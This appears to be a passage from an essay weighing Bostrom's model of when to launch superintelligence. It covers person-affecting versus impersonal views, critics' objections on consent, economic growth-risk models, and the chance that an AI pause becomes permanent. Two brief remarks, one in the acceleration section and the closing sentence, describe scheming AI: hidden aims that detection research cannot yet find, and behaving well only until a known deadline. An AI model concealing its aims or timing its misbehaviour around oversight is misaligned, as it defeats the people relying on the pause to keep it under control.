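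Even a modest concern for future generations makes the best wait much longer. A reader reran the basic model on the assumption that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, the best wait grows from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy falls from 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch falls from 18.6% to about 6%. Every wait in Bostrom's basic table grows by at least four years, and many grow by ten to twenty. If people would give up half of their life expectancy, the best wait is at least 28 years in every case.

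Delays grow this much because life expectancy changes slowly around its maximum. Someone who waits a few years past that point loses little life expectancy, while the risk to everyone who might live later keeps falling. Bostrom's short waits are therefore best only for people who place almost no value on those later lives.

Commentators disagree about how many people are like that. Oliver Habryka thinks the person-affecting view is an absurd basis for decisions about humanity's future. He argues that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. He also complains that the paper often states its conclusions without repeating the assumption behind them. Another participant replies that most people plainly care more about their living relatives than about distant descendants, citing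 falling birth rates and a survey in which people, when asked directly, did not regard extinction as uniquely bad.

Bostrom thinks the person-affecting view could form part of a sounder view, but he does not claim that it is correct or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks philosophers can usefully work out what each part of such a view implies. He says governments act more as if they want to benefit their present citizens than as if they give equal weight to everyone who might ever live. Habryka agrees, but points out that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether any exist.

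Häggström finds Bostrom's disclaimers too convenient. They let Bostrom tell anyone who calls the conclusion reckless that it merely follows from the assumptions, while policymakers may take it as advice. Häggström would hold him responsible for publishing this half of the analysis first and leaving the impersonal half for later work that may never appear. His main complaint is about consent. He concedes that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a ban, but he thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence.

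Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a global ban on advanced AI, raise the same issue in *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* As far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying, who have the most to gain, whether they want to put their families in severe danger for the chance of a cure. They recommend that people who hope to escape death sign up for brain preservation instead.

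Bostrom's answer to Kulveit also applies here. One can study the consequences of a launch without settling who should decide on it, just as a patient with the final word on an operation may still want to know the odds. Bostrom agrees that better brain preservation or longevity medicine would justify a slower approach to AI, but notes that very few people have chosen preservation. The effect can be roughly estimated with the model. If preservation could save half of those who would otherwise die before the launch, *m*₀ would halve, and at a risk of 20% waiting would be worthwhile if the risk fell by 0.9 percentage points a year, instead of 1.9.

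Häggström's criticism concerns what people may do with the arithmetic, not the arithmetic itself. A person can use the timing rule to find the launch date that would serve them best, but the 32% risk in the reader's example would fall equally on people who had refused to take it.

### Growth and the risk of extinction

Economists have asked a similar question about growth. Bostrom summarises a 2024 paper by Jones, which studies how long a society should run an AI that speeds up growth but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. The answer depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value.

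A simple version shows why. Suppose AI raises consumption by 10% a year and has a 1% yearly chance of killing everyone. Let *v* be the value people place on a year of life, measured in years of their own consumption. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile as long as

10% > 1% × *v*,

so society should stop when *v* reaches 10. Say that *v* is 6 today. It rises as people get richer, because another car adds less to a rich life than another year does.

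If people's satisfaction grows with the logarithm of their consumption, *v* reaches 10 only when they are about 55 times richer. That takes 40 years and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If satisfaction levels off faster (a relative risk aversion of 2), *v* reaches 10 when people are only 57% richer. They should then stop after four and a half years, at a total extinction risk of about 4%.

Jones also finds that people should accept much more risk if AI reduces mortality. This fits Bostrom's result, since longer life loses its value much more slowly than extra consumption does. Someone who wants faster AI mainly for economic growth therefore has a weaker case for taking large risks than someone who wants it to cure ageing.

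Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that speeding up all technology may lower the overall chance of an existential catastrophe, even if it raises the danger each year, because a society gets through its "time of perils" sooner.

Suppose a society needs 50 years to get through a dangerous period with a 0.5% yearly chance of extinction. The total risk is 22%. If it develops twice as fast and the yearly chance stays the same, the total risk drops to 12%. The whole reduction is in state risk, since step risk would be the same at either speed.

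For AI, the conclusion depends on whether safety speeds up as well. Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider an acceleration that favours no sector and so also advances protective technology, which a race to build stronger AI models need not do. They allow that acceleration can raise the overall risk when policy fails badly enough or when speed is itself dangerous. Scheming could easily be such a case. If researchers need a fixed number of years to learn how to detect hidden aims, and AI reaches dangerous capability in half the time it otherwise would, they will know less about detection when they need it.

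### Whether a halted field would restart

The models above leave out the possibility that a pause never ends. Bostrom lists this among many ways a pause could do harm, along with AI work shifting into the military and a heavy-handed system of enforcement developing. He fears that a short moratorium could become a permanent ban, or that governments might keep extending it.

He suggests how this could happen even if everyone intended to resume. When the launch date arrives, the dangers of launching are close and the benefits distant, so people choose to wait a little longer, and may do so again the next time. The decision may also always rest with officials who are healthy and not very old, and who therefore gain from waiting for decades. By the time those decades have passed, a new group with the same interests may have replaced them.

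The risk that a pause becomes permanent depends on its form. A pause by a leading company alone carries little risk, because it loses its effect as soon as a rival catches up. Bostrom sees more risk in a government moratorium, especially one that grows out of a popular movement against AI, and still more in a well-enforced international ban, because development could not continue anywhere else.

A small chance that a pause becomes permanent is enough to cancel its expected benefit. On the person-affecting view, a one-year pause that lowers the risk from 20% to 15% raises life expectancy from 1,120 years to about 1,162. A permanent ban would leave people with their ordinary 40 years. The pause is therefore harmful on average if it has more than a 3.7% chance of becoming permanent.

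The impersonal view gives a similar figure. If humanity needs superintelligence to reach its full potential, a permanent ban is almost as great a loss as extinction. The pause raises the chance of a good future from 80% to 85%, so a 5.9% chance of the pause becoming permanent would cancel the gain.

The views differ, however, on what counts as permanent. In Bostrom's model, only about 8% of people now alive would still be living after a century-long ban, so for the current population it would be nearly as bad as a permanent one. On the impersonal view, the delay itself is trivial, and the ban matters only because other dangers might strike while it lasts.

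Some critics doubt that anyone could keep AI from advancing for very long. According to *Bostrom Goes Unheard*, the economist Tyler Cowen and many others have essentially argued that the incentives to build it are too strong. The essay puts the chance of holding off advanced AI indefinitely above 1%, but below 10% if the technology is not especially hard to build and civilisation survives the next few decades. One of Bostrom's readers argues that even a totalitarian regime that suppressed AI would probably collapse in time.

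That range is not directly comparable with the 3.7% or the 5.9% because it combines the chance that the world agrees to stop with the chance that it then never resumes. If the combined chance is 2% and the chance of a global agreement is 20%, an agreement has a 10% chance of being permanent. That would be enough to make the one-year pause in the example not worthwhile, though a pause that removed much more risk would still be worthwhile.

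If the incentives to build AI are strong enough to restart development after any ban, they will also tempt countries to cheat while the ban lasts, and a pause that is easy to abandon gives less protection. A fixed end date would make a pause less likely to become permanent, but a scheming AI that understood the agreement would know exactly how long it had to behave well.
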